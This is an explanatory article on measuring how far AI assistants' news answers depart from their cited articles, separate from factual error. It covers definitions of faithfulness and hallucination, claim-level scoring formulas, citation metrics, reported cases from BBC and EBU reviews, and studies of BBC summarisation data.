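# Measuring how far AI news answers depart from their source article, as distinct from factual error

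## What it means for a news answer to depart from its article

When someone asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity about the news, it usually searches the web, draws on a few news reports and writes a short answer with links to some of them. The answer departs from a report it cites if it adds something to the report, changes something in it or contradicts it. This is different from factual error, because an answer can repeat an article exactly and still be wrong if the article was wrong or is out of date. An answer can also be correct but include things that are not in the article it cites.

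The audience for such answers is still fairly small. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents globally used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year before, and only 1% named AI as their main source. Far more people see AI answers in search engines. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that 57% of respondents in a multi-country survey had seen an AI search answer on any subject in the past week.

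### From question to cited answer

Most assistants that handle news use retrieval-augmented generation, which *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes as working information from external sources into the generation of text. A language model, a program that has learned to compose text from a very large body of examples, writes the answer. Products differ in the details, but the steps are searching, fetching pages, writing and attaching citations, and each can go wrong.

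The assistant first turns the question into search queries and receives a ranked list of pages. The answer can't depart from its source yet because it hasn't been written, but the search determines which articles it will draw on. If the top result is two years old, even a careful summary of it will give two-year-old information. The assistant may also be unable to reach the best report. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), from the *Columbia Journalism Review*, notes that many publishers have tried to block the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies, and that chatbots in an earlier test sometimes linked to syndicated or copied versions of an article instead of the original.

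Next the system fetches the pages, or parts of them. A paywall may leave only the opening lines, and a long article may reach the model as a few extracts. If the retrieved text omits a qualification from the twelfth paragraph, the answer will probably omit it too.

The model then writes an answer using the question and the fetched text, which it can misstate. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) compiled from journalists' reviews of assistants, includes a Perplexity answer that said Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. Putin was prime minister for four of those years, and the Lithuanian reviewer suspected that a source describing 25 years of *rule* had led to the mistake. The model can also fill gaps from its training data, which ends before the question is asked. In May 2025 ChatGPT named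 Francis as the current pope. The page it cited reported that Francis had died and that Leo XIV was now pope, so the error probably came from outdated training data.

Finally, an answer can depart from its article in its citations. Some systems have the model mark its sources as it writes, while others match pages to the finished text. Ding and colleagues built a simple version of the second kind for an experiment by entering a ChatGPT answer into Google as a search query and attaching the top results. A link added this way leads to a page on the same subject but doesn't show where the sentence came from. A link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the answer at all. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer credited Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025)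 reports that the video contained none of the information in the answer.

A long list of links is a poor sign of an answer's quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit in which every model was told to cite its sources, found that citation rates did not correspond to accuracy.

### A vocabulary for departures

An outside evaluator usually cannot see which step failed, so they measure departure by comparing the finished answer with the article.

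In an invented example, a local paper reports that the town council voted 7 to 4 to close the swimming pool. An assistant answers that the council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool, which opened in 1974, and links the sentence to the article. The pool did open in 1974, but the date isn't in the article.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a council voted 7 to 4 to close a pool, and an AI assistant says that the council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool, which opened in 1974. The newspaper's report is the *source article*, meaning the news report that an answer draws on, cites or names. The assistant's sentence contains three *claims*, which are checkable statements reworded so that each makes sense alone: the council voted to close the pool, the vote was 7 to 4, and the pool opened in 1974. A claim is *supported* if a reader of the article would agree that the article states or implies it. Both claims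 about the vote are supported. The claim about the opening date is *unverifiable* because the article neither supports nor contradicts it. If the assistant had given the vote as 8 to 3, that claim would be *contradicted*. A claim is *unsupported* if it is either contradicted or unverifiable.

An answer is *faithful* when it contains only what its source supports. Its *divergence* is the share of its claims that the source does not support, which is one in three here. A *factual error* is a claim that is false about the world, regardless of what the source contains, and the swimming pool answer has none. The link at the end of the sentence is an *attribution*, which ties a claim to a named outlet or a cited page.

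"Unverifiable" can mislead, because it means only that the claim can't be verified from this article; anyone could confirm the date at the town archive. The label therefore depends on the *reference set*, the article or articles the evaluator checks the answer against. If the assistant took the date from a second newspaper, an evaluator who checked both papers would find every claim supported. An answer that combines several outlets, a *synthesis*, can thus look unfaithful only because the evaluator checked it against one of them.

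### Faithful or not, true or not

Crossing the two questions gives four cells. The real cases below all come from the BBC and EBU toolkit.

| | True, or at least not plainly false | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The council voted 7 to 4 (invented case) | NATO has 30 members (Copilot, citing a 2023 CBC story) |
| **Unfaithful** | The pool opened in 1974 (invented case); Jordan Bardella lacks "experience" (ChatGPT) | US tariffs fell on "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini, citing the White House) |

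The NATO answer came from a question that the Canadian broadcaster CBC put to Copilot. The answer said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden was still waiting to join. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. According to the toolkit, Copilot cited the CBC story accurately, but the story was out of date. A check that compares the answer with the article will pass it, and more careful writing would not have caught the problem, because the mistake was in the choice of page. A strict reader could object that a present-tense sentence in a 2023 article describes the situation in 2023, so an answer that drops the date changes the meaning. The objection is fair, and dating the figure to the CBC report would at least have warned the reader, but comparing the two texts alone gives little reason to raise the objection.

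Gemini's answer about tariffs was factually wrong and also departed from its source. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini said those on Canada and Mexico applied to "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House document it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for the two countries' failure to act on fentanyl trafficking. Nobody had put a tariff on goods containing fentanyl. If every case were like this one, there would be little need to distinguish factual error from departure from the source.

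A claim can be false without contradicting its source, though. When asked about bird flu, ChatGPT said that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had prevention zones that required farmers to keep poultry indoors. The BBC's reviewer said that all of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, that Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors at the time, and that the statement did not appear in the cited BBC piece. If the piece did not address the matter, the claim is labelled unverifiable, like the swimming pool's opening date. Someone who has only the article cannot tell a harmless true addition from an invention.

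The Bardella case is the most debatable. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked ChatGPT what Marine Le Pen had done. The answer mentioned Bardella, her successor as leader of the National Rally party, as a possible presidential candidate in 2027 and added that he lacked "experience". RTVE's reviewer noted that the source suggested a lack of "preparation", and called this "a very relevant nuance". The difference matters because a politician can be new to office and thoroughly prepared for it. But whether Bardella lacks experience is a matter of judgement, so a fact-checker would hesitate to mark the sentence false. Another reader might accept "experience" as a loose paraphrase. When the wording is this close, readers will sometimes disagree about whether the source supports the claim.

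The toolkit does not separate departures from a source from factual errors. Its definition of accuracy covers both agreement with known facts and faithfulness to a cited source. It classes Copilot's NATO answer and ChatGPT's pope answer together as out of date, although Copilot's source contained the error and ChatGPT's source contained the correction. That makes sense for a newsroom, which would consider both answers failures, but a developer cannot tell from a single accuracy score whether to fix the search or the writing.

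### Who is harmed

A reader who comes away with a false belief is worse off in either row of the table. In the faithful row, a reader who doubts the NATO figure and clicks the link will find a real CBC story that gives the same figure.

True but unsupported claims also do harm, though less visibly. Someone who follows the swimming pool link to confirm the date will not find the date there, and cannot tell whether the assistant took it from another page or made it up. Readers who check sources are the most exposed to this problem. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so to verify the news or learn about its source. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, about a third of US adults who get news from chatbots struggled to separate true claims from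 false ones.

Departing from an article can also harm the outlet that published it. In the answer about Musk, Gemini took a satirical Radio France segment, added words to a quotation from it and presented the joke as fact. The broadcaster's reviewer objected that false information was now circulating under Radio France's name. Perplexity, given the same question, found nothing on the subject from the Georgian site 1tv.ge, yet concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" Musk had not made the salute. An outlet credited with a denial it never published has grounds to complain, whether or not the denial is true.

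The outlet's reputation may also suffer. In a BBC-Ipsos survey summarised in the foreword to the EBU report, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. These answers reflect how respondents expect they would react to errors. They do not show how people would react to a true sentence wrongly credited to a newspaper.

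### How readers treat citations

People can blame a news outlet for a chatbot's answer because they extend their trust in the outlet to the answer. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, a study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in the United States and India. Interviewees largely transferred their opinion of a cited source to the chatbot's text, "regardless of fidelity to those sources". Most assumed that the text reflected the linked page. In *Where Information Comes From*, a chapter of the same CNTI project, one American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". CJR describes a separate set of 20 interviews at Northwestern University, in which people scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without clicking. Some called this a "transitive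 property", meaning that they could trust the answer because they trusted CNN. Both samples are too small to show how common the habit is.

Experiments give firmer evidence that links raise trust, though their results differ on whether the quality of the links matters. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults material from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, most of them about public policy. Adding reference links raised trust and willingness to share by the same amount even when the links were broken, invalid or invented. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. The results probably differ because the random links came from other participants' questions, so many pointed to plainly unrelated sites, whereas a dead or invented link can look respectable until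 someone opens it.

Few people open the sources an answer cites. Participants in Ding's experiment checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and hovering the mouse over a number to see the address counted as a check. In browsing data from the Pew Research Center, people who saw a Google AI summary clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits. Only about 1% clicked a source link inside the summary, as The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reported. Neither study was specific to news. People who use chatbots for news report clicking more often. In a Reuters Institute survey covering 27 markets, 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot, which is close to half of those users. The institute warns that people may overstate such habits.

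*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US users of AI, in which about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, although only 14 people said they always did. It also reports an experiment in which 5,151 participants rated a chatbot that answered questions about gardening, arithmetic and medicine. Source labels and confidence labels had only a small effect on the ratings, and the effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was correct. News readers seldom learn this, so their first impression may last longer. CNTI's interviewees mostly checked an answer when it clashed with what they already believed or when the stakes were high, and an answer that replaced "preparation" with "experience" would rarely meet either condition.

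## How support by a source is defined and scored

Evaluators need a rule for deciding whether an article supports a sentence in an AI answer, and a way to combine these decisions into a score. The rules come from research on automatic summarisation and language understanding, much of it older than ChatGPT. The choice of rule can change how an answer is judged.

### Three definitions

Researchers who study summarisation call unsupported content *hallucination*. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if the input document doesn't support every part of it. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material from the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material the document doesn't contain.

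Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One summariser produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't describe him as a former mayor. Another summariser produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" is extrinsic because it doesn't appear in the article. A third summary mentioned the 2016 election. The year is also extrinsic because the article doesn't date the election, but it was correct, and Maynez and colleagues call an addition like this a *factual hallucination*.

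Later authors changed the meaning of the terms. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) uses *intrinsic* for content that contradicts the source and *extrinsic* for content that cannot be verified from it. If an article mentions an earthquake in 2020, moving it to 2015 is intrinsic and adding a flood is extrinsic. The two usages often agree, but "Nigel" is extrinsic under the earlier usage and intrinsic under the later one, because the article calls him Zac. Maynez and colleagues class "former London mayoral candidate", which another summariser applied to Goldsmith, as intrinsic, but it is extrinsic under the later usage because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Rates of intrinsic hallucination from different papers may therefore measure different things. The labels *contradicted* and *unverifiable* match the later usage.

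Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, start from the reader. Their test, *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS), asks whether someone would accept the sentence "According to the source, X". In the formal version, a system produces a sentence *s* together with *P*, one or more passages from a body of documents. The sentence passes if it meets three conditions:

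- it is interpretable in its context;
- it amounts to a declarative statement that makes sense alone once the reader knows the date;
- a "generic hearer" will, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm "According to *P*, *s*".

The phrase about confidence leaves the strictness to whoever runs the evaluation.

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The evaluator restates the reply as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and compares that with the source passage. The passage gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release, so the evaluator can calculate his age and count the reply as supported.

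The test does not measure truth. The AIS instructions tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. In one of the instructions' examples, the answer is that the New York subway opened "in late 1904", but the source gives only the year. Annotators must mark this answer as not fully attributable, even though the subway did open in October 1904.

*Textual entailment* is the oldest of the three ideas. Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that, in the strict linguistic sense, A entails B if B is true in every model (roughly, every way the world could be) in which A is true. Engineers wanted a definition closer to ordinary reading, so Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini proposed that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. Their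 definition appeared in the opening paper of the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from a competition run by PASCAL, a European research network. The relation is directional. "Guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first.

Later datasets split the cases without entailment into contradiction and neutral. For example, a caption about a woman talking on the phone beside a dog entails that she is on the phone and contradicts the statement that she is asleep. It is neutral on whether she is walking the dog. Entailment, contradiction and neutral correspond to supported, contradicted and unverifiable.

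### Where the definitions disagree

All three definitions allow paraphrase, but they differ on paraphrases that leave something out. Suppose an article reports that a council voted to close its swimming pool and build a larger one next door. The sentence "The council voted to close its swimming pool" strictly follows from the article, but AIS annotators would have to reject it because their instructions rule out any output that is misleading or "missing important context". Annotators must also consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a question taken from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR. ChatGPT's replacement of "preparation" with "experience" in its answer about Jordan Bardella would probably fail that test, though an entailment annotator might accept it.

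The definitions also differ on how certain an inference must be. PASCAL accepted inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". One text in its dataset mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Annotators marked the pair as entailed, although he could have survived into 1994. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to apply their test strictly and to make no further assumptions. Harrison's age passes that test because it needs only arithmetic, but the cardinal's year of death might not.

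Common knowledge is harder to handle. The guidelines for the second PASCAL challenge, which Poliak reprints, let annotators assume, for example, that a country's president is also its citizen. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, say that a claim may follow from the text and background knowledge together, but not from background knowledge alone. In an example from an earlier round, a text that describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion, though he is one and many readers know it. The swimming pool's opening date is unsupported for the same reason, even if many people in the town remember it. AIS annotators may use even less background knowledge. Their guidelines reject a rugby summary partly because it calls the club Saracens "the sarries", a nickname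 that any follower of English rugby would recognise.

Because of this limit on common knowledge, the result depends on how the evaluator splits a sentence. Maynez and colleagues count a journalist's phrase "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination if, in a hypothetical article, Barack Obama and the office of US president are both mentioned but not connected. Under the rule that Bentivogli and colleagues use, an article reporting that Barack Obama visited Kenya would support "President Obama visited Kenya", because the reader needs both the article and common knowledge to infer it. If the evaluator splits off "Obama was president" as a separate claim, common knowledge alone establishes it, so the article no longer counts as support for it.

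Whether an article supports a claim can also depend on when each was written. Take Copilot's statement that NATO has 30 members. The 2005 guidelines told annotators to ignore tense, so a present-tense article from 2023 supports the statement whenever Copilot makes it. Bentivogli and colleagues interpret the verbs in each text relative to its publication date, so the same article cannot support a present-tense claim made after Sweden joined in 2024. Evaluators of news answers should state which rule they use.

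Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that are factual and improve a summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) agrees that correct information from outside the source could lead to better summaries. Rashkin and colleagues leave the decision to whoever uses their test. Accepting true additions is reasonable when a summary is read on its own, but harder to defend when an answer links the added information to a page that doesn't contain it.

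### From an answer to a set of labels

The evaluator splits the answer into claims before applying any of these definitions. Bentivogli and colleagues took a summary sentence that said Martha Stewart was about to leave prison and seemed to have had a makeover on the cover of *Newsweek*. They split it into four statements: she was about to leave Alderson Federal Prison Camp, she seemed to have had a makeover on the cover, she seemed to have had a makeover, and she was on the cover. If the makeover were made up, the summary would lose two points for one mistake because two of the statements mention it.

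No rule settles how finely to split an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but also into claims as trivial as "California exists". Such trivial claims inflate the score. In the example of the pool that opened in 1974, the article supports two of the three claims. Adding "there is a council", "there is a pool" and "a vote took place" raises the support rate from 67% to 83% without changing the answer.

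Next the evaluator restores missing context so that each claim makes sense alone. Too little context can change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and mark it false. To test whether a claim has enough context, they propose writing a second version with as much context as possible, gathering evidence for both, and seeing whether the verdicts differ. The verdicts can also match for the wrong reason. "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because of a building designer named John Miller, when the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

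Adding too much context to a claim is also a risk. The sentence about Stewart said only "prison", and the evaluators added the prison's name from the surrounding article. A second article that reported her release without naming the prison would support the original sentence but not the expanded claim. Rashkin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by hiding the source while annotators decide what an answer means, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in the answer. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's claim-splitting program, puts inferred context in square brackets so that a checker can see what it added.

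Some sentences have no clear meaning. Claimify drops a sentence if the question and surrounding text don't show which reading is right, and AIS percentages cover only outputs that annotators could interpret. Both choices are sensible, but they remove vague sentences from the total, so fewer sentences are checked when a model writes vaguely. Evaluators should report how much of each answer was not scored.

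An article may support a report of what someone said, such as "the minister said the plan was safe", while contradicting the claim itself, "the plan is safe". Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, found that their checker often treated statements such as "claims circulating online" as assertions of fact and marked them as contradicted. They put reported claims in a separate category and left them out of the scoring. This is a reasonable fix for fact-checking questions, but it could exclude much of an answer about the news.

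The evaluator then chooses the reference set, which can be one article, the pages cited for a particular sentence, or every page that the answer cites. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use the pages cited in the sentence, so a sentence without a citation fails automatically. Vykopal and colleagues are more lenient and compare uncited passages with all the pages in the conversation. Their program also divides the pages into 500-character chunks and gives the checker the five most relevant chunks for each claim, roughly 400 words in all. A claim can therefore look unverifiable if its supporting passage is outside those chunks. Choosing the reference set is harder when an answer combines several outlets' coverage of one story.

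Finally, a person or an automatic checker labels each claim. The choice of labels limits what can be calculated. The AIS question has only two answers, so "late 1904" gets the same "no" as a guideline example that credits six basketball players with four awards each when the source credits only two of them with four. Liu and colleagues use full, partial and no support, but "no support" can cover both a page that contradicts a sentence and a page that never mentions its subject. A contradiction rate can be calculated only when contradicted and unverifiable claims have separate labels, as they do in the scheme used by Vykopal and colleagues.

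### The formulas

Let an answer contain *n* claims, of which the reference set supports *S* and contradicts *C*, and of which *T* are true about the world. Then

$$\text{support rate}=\frac{S}{n},\qquad \text{contradiction rate}=\frac{C}{n},\qquad \text{truth rate}=\frac{T}{n}.$$

Divergence is one minus the support rate. Reporting the contradiction rate beside it shows how much of the divergence conflicts with the article and how much only goes beyond it. The groundedness score used by Vykopal and colleagues is a support rate with all cited pages as the reference set. Measuring the truth rate requires evidence from outside the reference set, and fact-checkers should separately report any claims they can't settle.

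Liu and colleagues score the links as well as the text:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{statements fully supported by their own citations}}{\text{statements that need support}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{F+J}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *J* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. Each statement is a whole sentence, and nearly all statements need support. Liu and colleagues exempt the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user, but they require a source even for common-sense statements such as "The Pope is Catholic".

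In one worked example, an answer has three sentences. The first has two citations, each supporting half of it. The second has one citation, which doesn't support it, and the third has none. Citation recall is 1/3 because only the first sentence is fully supported, and citation precision is 2/3 because two of the three citations help support the sentences they are attached to. The two measures detect different problems. For example, an answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

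Support rate and citation recall can also give different results. If an answer takes a fact from one newspaper but cites another for it, the claim counts as supported when the reference set includes both papers, but the sentence fails citation recall. Citation recall is the more relevant measure for an outlet credited with something it never published.

None of these measures penalises omission. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a summariser could get a perfect entailment score by copying the article's first sentence. A fuller evaluation therefore includes coverage:

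$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{main points of the article that the answer conveys}}{\text{main points of the article}}$$

Coverage reverses the comparison and measures how many of the article's main points the answer entails. Someone must first decide what those points are. *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes one method, which takes units no longer than a clause from summaries written by people. If the main points of the article about the two pools are the closure and the new building, an answer that mentions only the closure has 100% support and 50% coverage. Coverage is a suitable measure when the user asks for a summary of the article. If the user asks only how the council voted, the answer doesn't need the other points, and a low score is not a fault. Metropolitansky and Larson use "coverage" differently, to mean how much of the answer's checkable content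 a splitting program captures.

### Why word overlap does not measure support

Before these measures, researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE doesn't use the article itself, so a summary can lose points for including a detail that is in the article but not in the reference summary.

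Shared words are also poor evidence of shared meaning. If the reference is "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool", then "The council voted 4 to 7 to close the pool" has the same ten words and so gets a perfect score for single-word overlap, although the motion now fails. "Councillors backed shutting the pool by seven votes to four" is a faithful paraphrase but shares only three of its ten words with the reference.

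Real summaries show the same problem. The summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" became mayor of London got the first name, the party and the outcome wrong, yet scored 45.7 out of 100 on single-word overlap. Comparing words with the article itself would not fix this. In an example from *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), a summariser correctly wrote that three fugitives were involved, although the number appears nowhere in the article. A reader can count the fugitives, but a program that searches for the word "three" will report an unsupported addition.

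Maynez and colleagues measured how closely automatic scores matched human judgements of faithfulness in news summaries, using a correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking. The ROUGE variants had correlations between 0.16 and 0.20. A score from a program trained to recognise entailment reached 0.43, which still leaves plenty of disagreement with human readers. The entailment score's correlation with judgements of factual truth was only 0.26, as one would expect from a program that has only the article to check against.

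### Six claims, two labels

Suppose an assistant answers a question about the swimming pool: "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the swimming pool, which opened in 1974. Its last day is 31 March, and repairs would have cost £2 million. The council plans to turn the site into a car park." The article gives the same vote, closing date and repair cost, but the reporter misread the surveyor's estimate, which was £3 million. The article also correctly reports that the council plans to build flats on the site.

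| Claim | Compared with the article | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the pool | Supported | True |
| The vote was 7 to 4 | Supported | True |
| The pool's last day is 31 March | Supported | True |
| Repairs would have cost £2 million | Supported | False |
| The pool opened in 1974 | Unverifiable | True |
| The council plans a car park on the site | Contradicted | False |

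The support rate is 4/6 and so is the truth rate. It would be easy to conclude that the same four claims passed both checks, but only three did. Cross-tabulating the labels claim by claim shows where the others fall:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Unsupported** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The totals alone don't show this. If the article supports four of an answer's six claims and four of the six are true, then two, three or four claims could pass both checks. If four pass, the article is sound and the model added two falsehoods, so the developer should work on the writing. If two pass, the model repeated two errors from the article and added two true facts from elsewhere, so the developer needs better articles and better citations.

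The two rates can move in opposite directions. If the assistant had given the correct repair cost of £3 million, that claim would have contradicted the article. Support would have fallen to 3/6 and truth would have risen to 5/6. A developer who rewarded only support would train the model to repeat the misreading.

### Claim, sentence or whole answer

The same answer's support rate falls from 67% to 33% if the evaluator counts sentences. The first sentence fails because of the opening date and the third because of the car park, so the only supported sentence is the one with the wrong repair cost. If the evaluator asks whether the article supports the whole answer, the rate is 0%.

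The gap grows with the length of the answer. If an answer contains ten claims and each is supported with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, the probability that all ten are supported is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported by the source. About 40% of answers will then contain at least one unsupported claim, so both figures can accurately describe the same system. With twenty claims per answer, that share rises to about 64%. For 90% of ten-claim answers to be fully supported, the support rate per claim must be about 99%.

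Claims in an answer probably don't fail independently. One badly chosen page can leave every claim that depends on it unsupported, so failures tend to cluster. At an average support rate of 95%, the share of ten-claim answers that are fully supported could range from 50%, if each failing answer had exactly one unsupported claim, to 95%, if every claim in each failing answer were unsupported. Evaluators can't calculate this share from the average support rate, so they need to count fully supported answers directly.

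Evaluators can score a set of answers by pooling all their claims, which gives longer answers more weight, or by averaging the answers' individual scores, which weights every answer equally. Suppose one answer has two claims, both supported, and another has eighteen, of which nine are supported. Pooling gives 11/20, or 55%, while averaging gives 75%.

Claims are the most useful unit for finding out what went wrong, but splitting an answer into claims can hide errors in how they fit together. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole news summaries because two statements can each be supported but mislead together. Suppose the article reports that the pool closed in March and the mayor resigned in May. An answer that reads "The mayor resigned, and then the pool closed" contains two supported claims in the wrong order. A claim-by-claim check will pass it unless the splitter lists the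 order of events as a separate claim.

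## Controlled tests with one news article as the source

Evaluators can most easily measure how far an answer departs from its source when they know exactly what the model read. Researchers therefore give a model one article, ask for a summary or an answer, and compare the output with the article. The model doesn't search for other sources, so anything the article doesn't support came from the model, which either misread the text or added something from its training.

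In these tests, the share of summaries that fail ranges from about 3% to about 80%. Some models depart from the source less often than others, but much of the range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a failure and what the models were trained to imitate.

### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

The early work used XSum, a collection of BBC articles. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the collection, which was built from 226,711 articles dating from 2010 to 2017. Each article opened with a sentence that summed up the story. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence and used it as the reference summary, which a program had to approximate from the remaining text. One article's remaining text begins by placing "the incident" on a beach near Lisbon. Only the removed sentence introduces the incident, in which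 a light aircraft made an emergency landing and killed a man and a child.

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 of these articles at random and collected summaries from four programs trained on XSum. Three annotators compared each summary, as well as the BBC's own opening sentence, with the article and marked any words the article didn't support. A summary failed only if all three annotators had marked the same word.

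Between 73% and 79% of the programs' summaries failed, and so did 77% of the sentences that BBC journalists had written. The journalists wrote each sentence as part of its article, and it became unsupported only when Narayan and colleagues removed it from the version that evaluators saw.

The programs misrepresented something in the article more often than the journalists did, in 17% to 20% of summaries compared with 7% of the journalists' sentences. They included material from outside the article less often, in 63% to 72% of summaries compared with 73% of the journalists' sentences.

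Maynez and colleagues then had annotators check the programs' failed summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. They left out the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be true. Depending on the program, only 3% to 11% of the failed summaries were true. The program with the highest share was built on BERT, a language model that was trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on BBC articles.

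### Why a later study found more true additions

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, also used XSum but judged the additions much more favourably. They extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 summaries by BART, a newer program. Five annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled each item by checking the article first and then the web.

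| Label | Share of items |
|---|---|
| The article supports it | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| Misuses something in the article | 1.9% |

Just over half of the items added from outside the article were therefore true. One article reported that a dog walker had found an abandoned chameleon at Marl Park, and BART correctly added that the park was in Cardiff. In another case, BART set the 2014 Sydney siege in "the Waverley cafe", an incorrect name that did not appear in the article.

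Both papers accept true additions that help the reader, but Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail outweighed any number of true ones. For example, the summary that correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 was about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate". Cao and colleagues would have counted the year as a true addition, but the summary as a whole is false because no such MP existed.

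Judging whole summaries is stricter than judging each addition separately when a summary contains several additions. But BART's summaries averaged only about one unsupported item each, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop from a half to a tenth.

The kind of content a study checks also matters. Cao and colleagues looked only at names, places, dates and numbers. The passages that Maynez's annotators marked averaged six to eight words, which is long enough to contain an invented event. One program wrote that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". A check of names and numbers will miss a false claim about what happened if the names and numbers in it are correct.

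BART may also have encoded more facts than the earlier programs. It was trained on general text before XSum, as was the BERT-based program, which made the most true additions of the four. Nobody ran both methods on the same summaries, so it's unknown how much each difference contributed.

### How XSum taught programs to add facts

News writers usually give a person's full name and title once, near the top, and a shorter form after that. With its first sentence removed, an XSum article about the migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the text BART received.

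Cao and colleagues found that in about three quarters of XSum's training articles, the BBC's sentence contained a name, date or number missing from the rest of the article. A program trained on XSum can match such sentences only by supplying details it hasn't been given. Details about a famous politician may have appeared in other articles it was trained on. The program may have no information about a café in Sydney, but its training still rewards it for naming one.

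To find out where BART's true additions came from, Cao and colleagues trained one model on XSum and another on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail* to fill in a missing name or number in a summary. The XSum model gave many of BART's true additions a high probability, while the other model gave them a very low one. The researchers then searched both collections for the ten training articles most similar to each story. When the XSum model gave an added item a much higher probability than the other model did, the item appeared an average of 2.2 times in the similar XSum articles but only 0.8 times in the CNN and *Daily Mail* ones. This suggests that BART learned many of the facts from other BBC stories.

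In a further experiment, they trained BART on sets of articles with different proportions of these mismatched summaries. As the proportion rose, fewer of the names and numbers in BART's output were true, according to an automatic classifier. But BART's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, went up, so a developer who watched only ROUGE would have seen an improvement.

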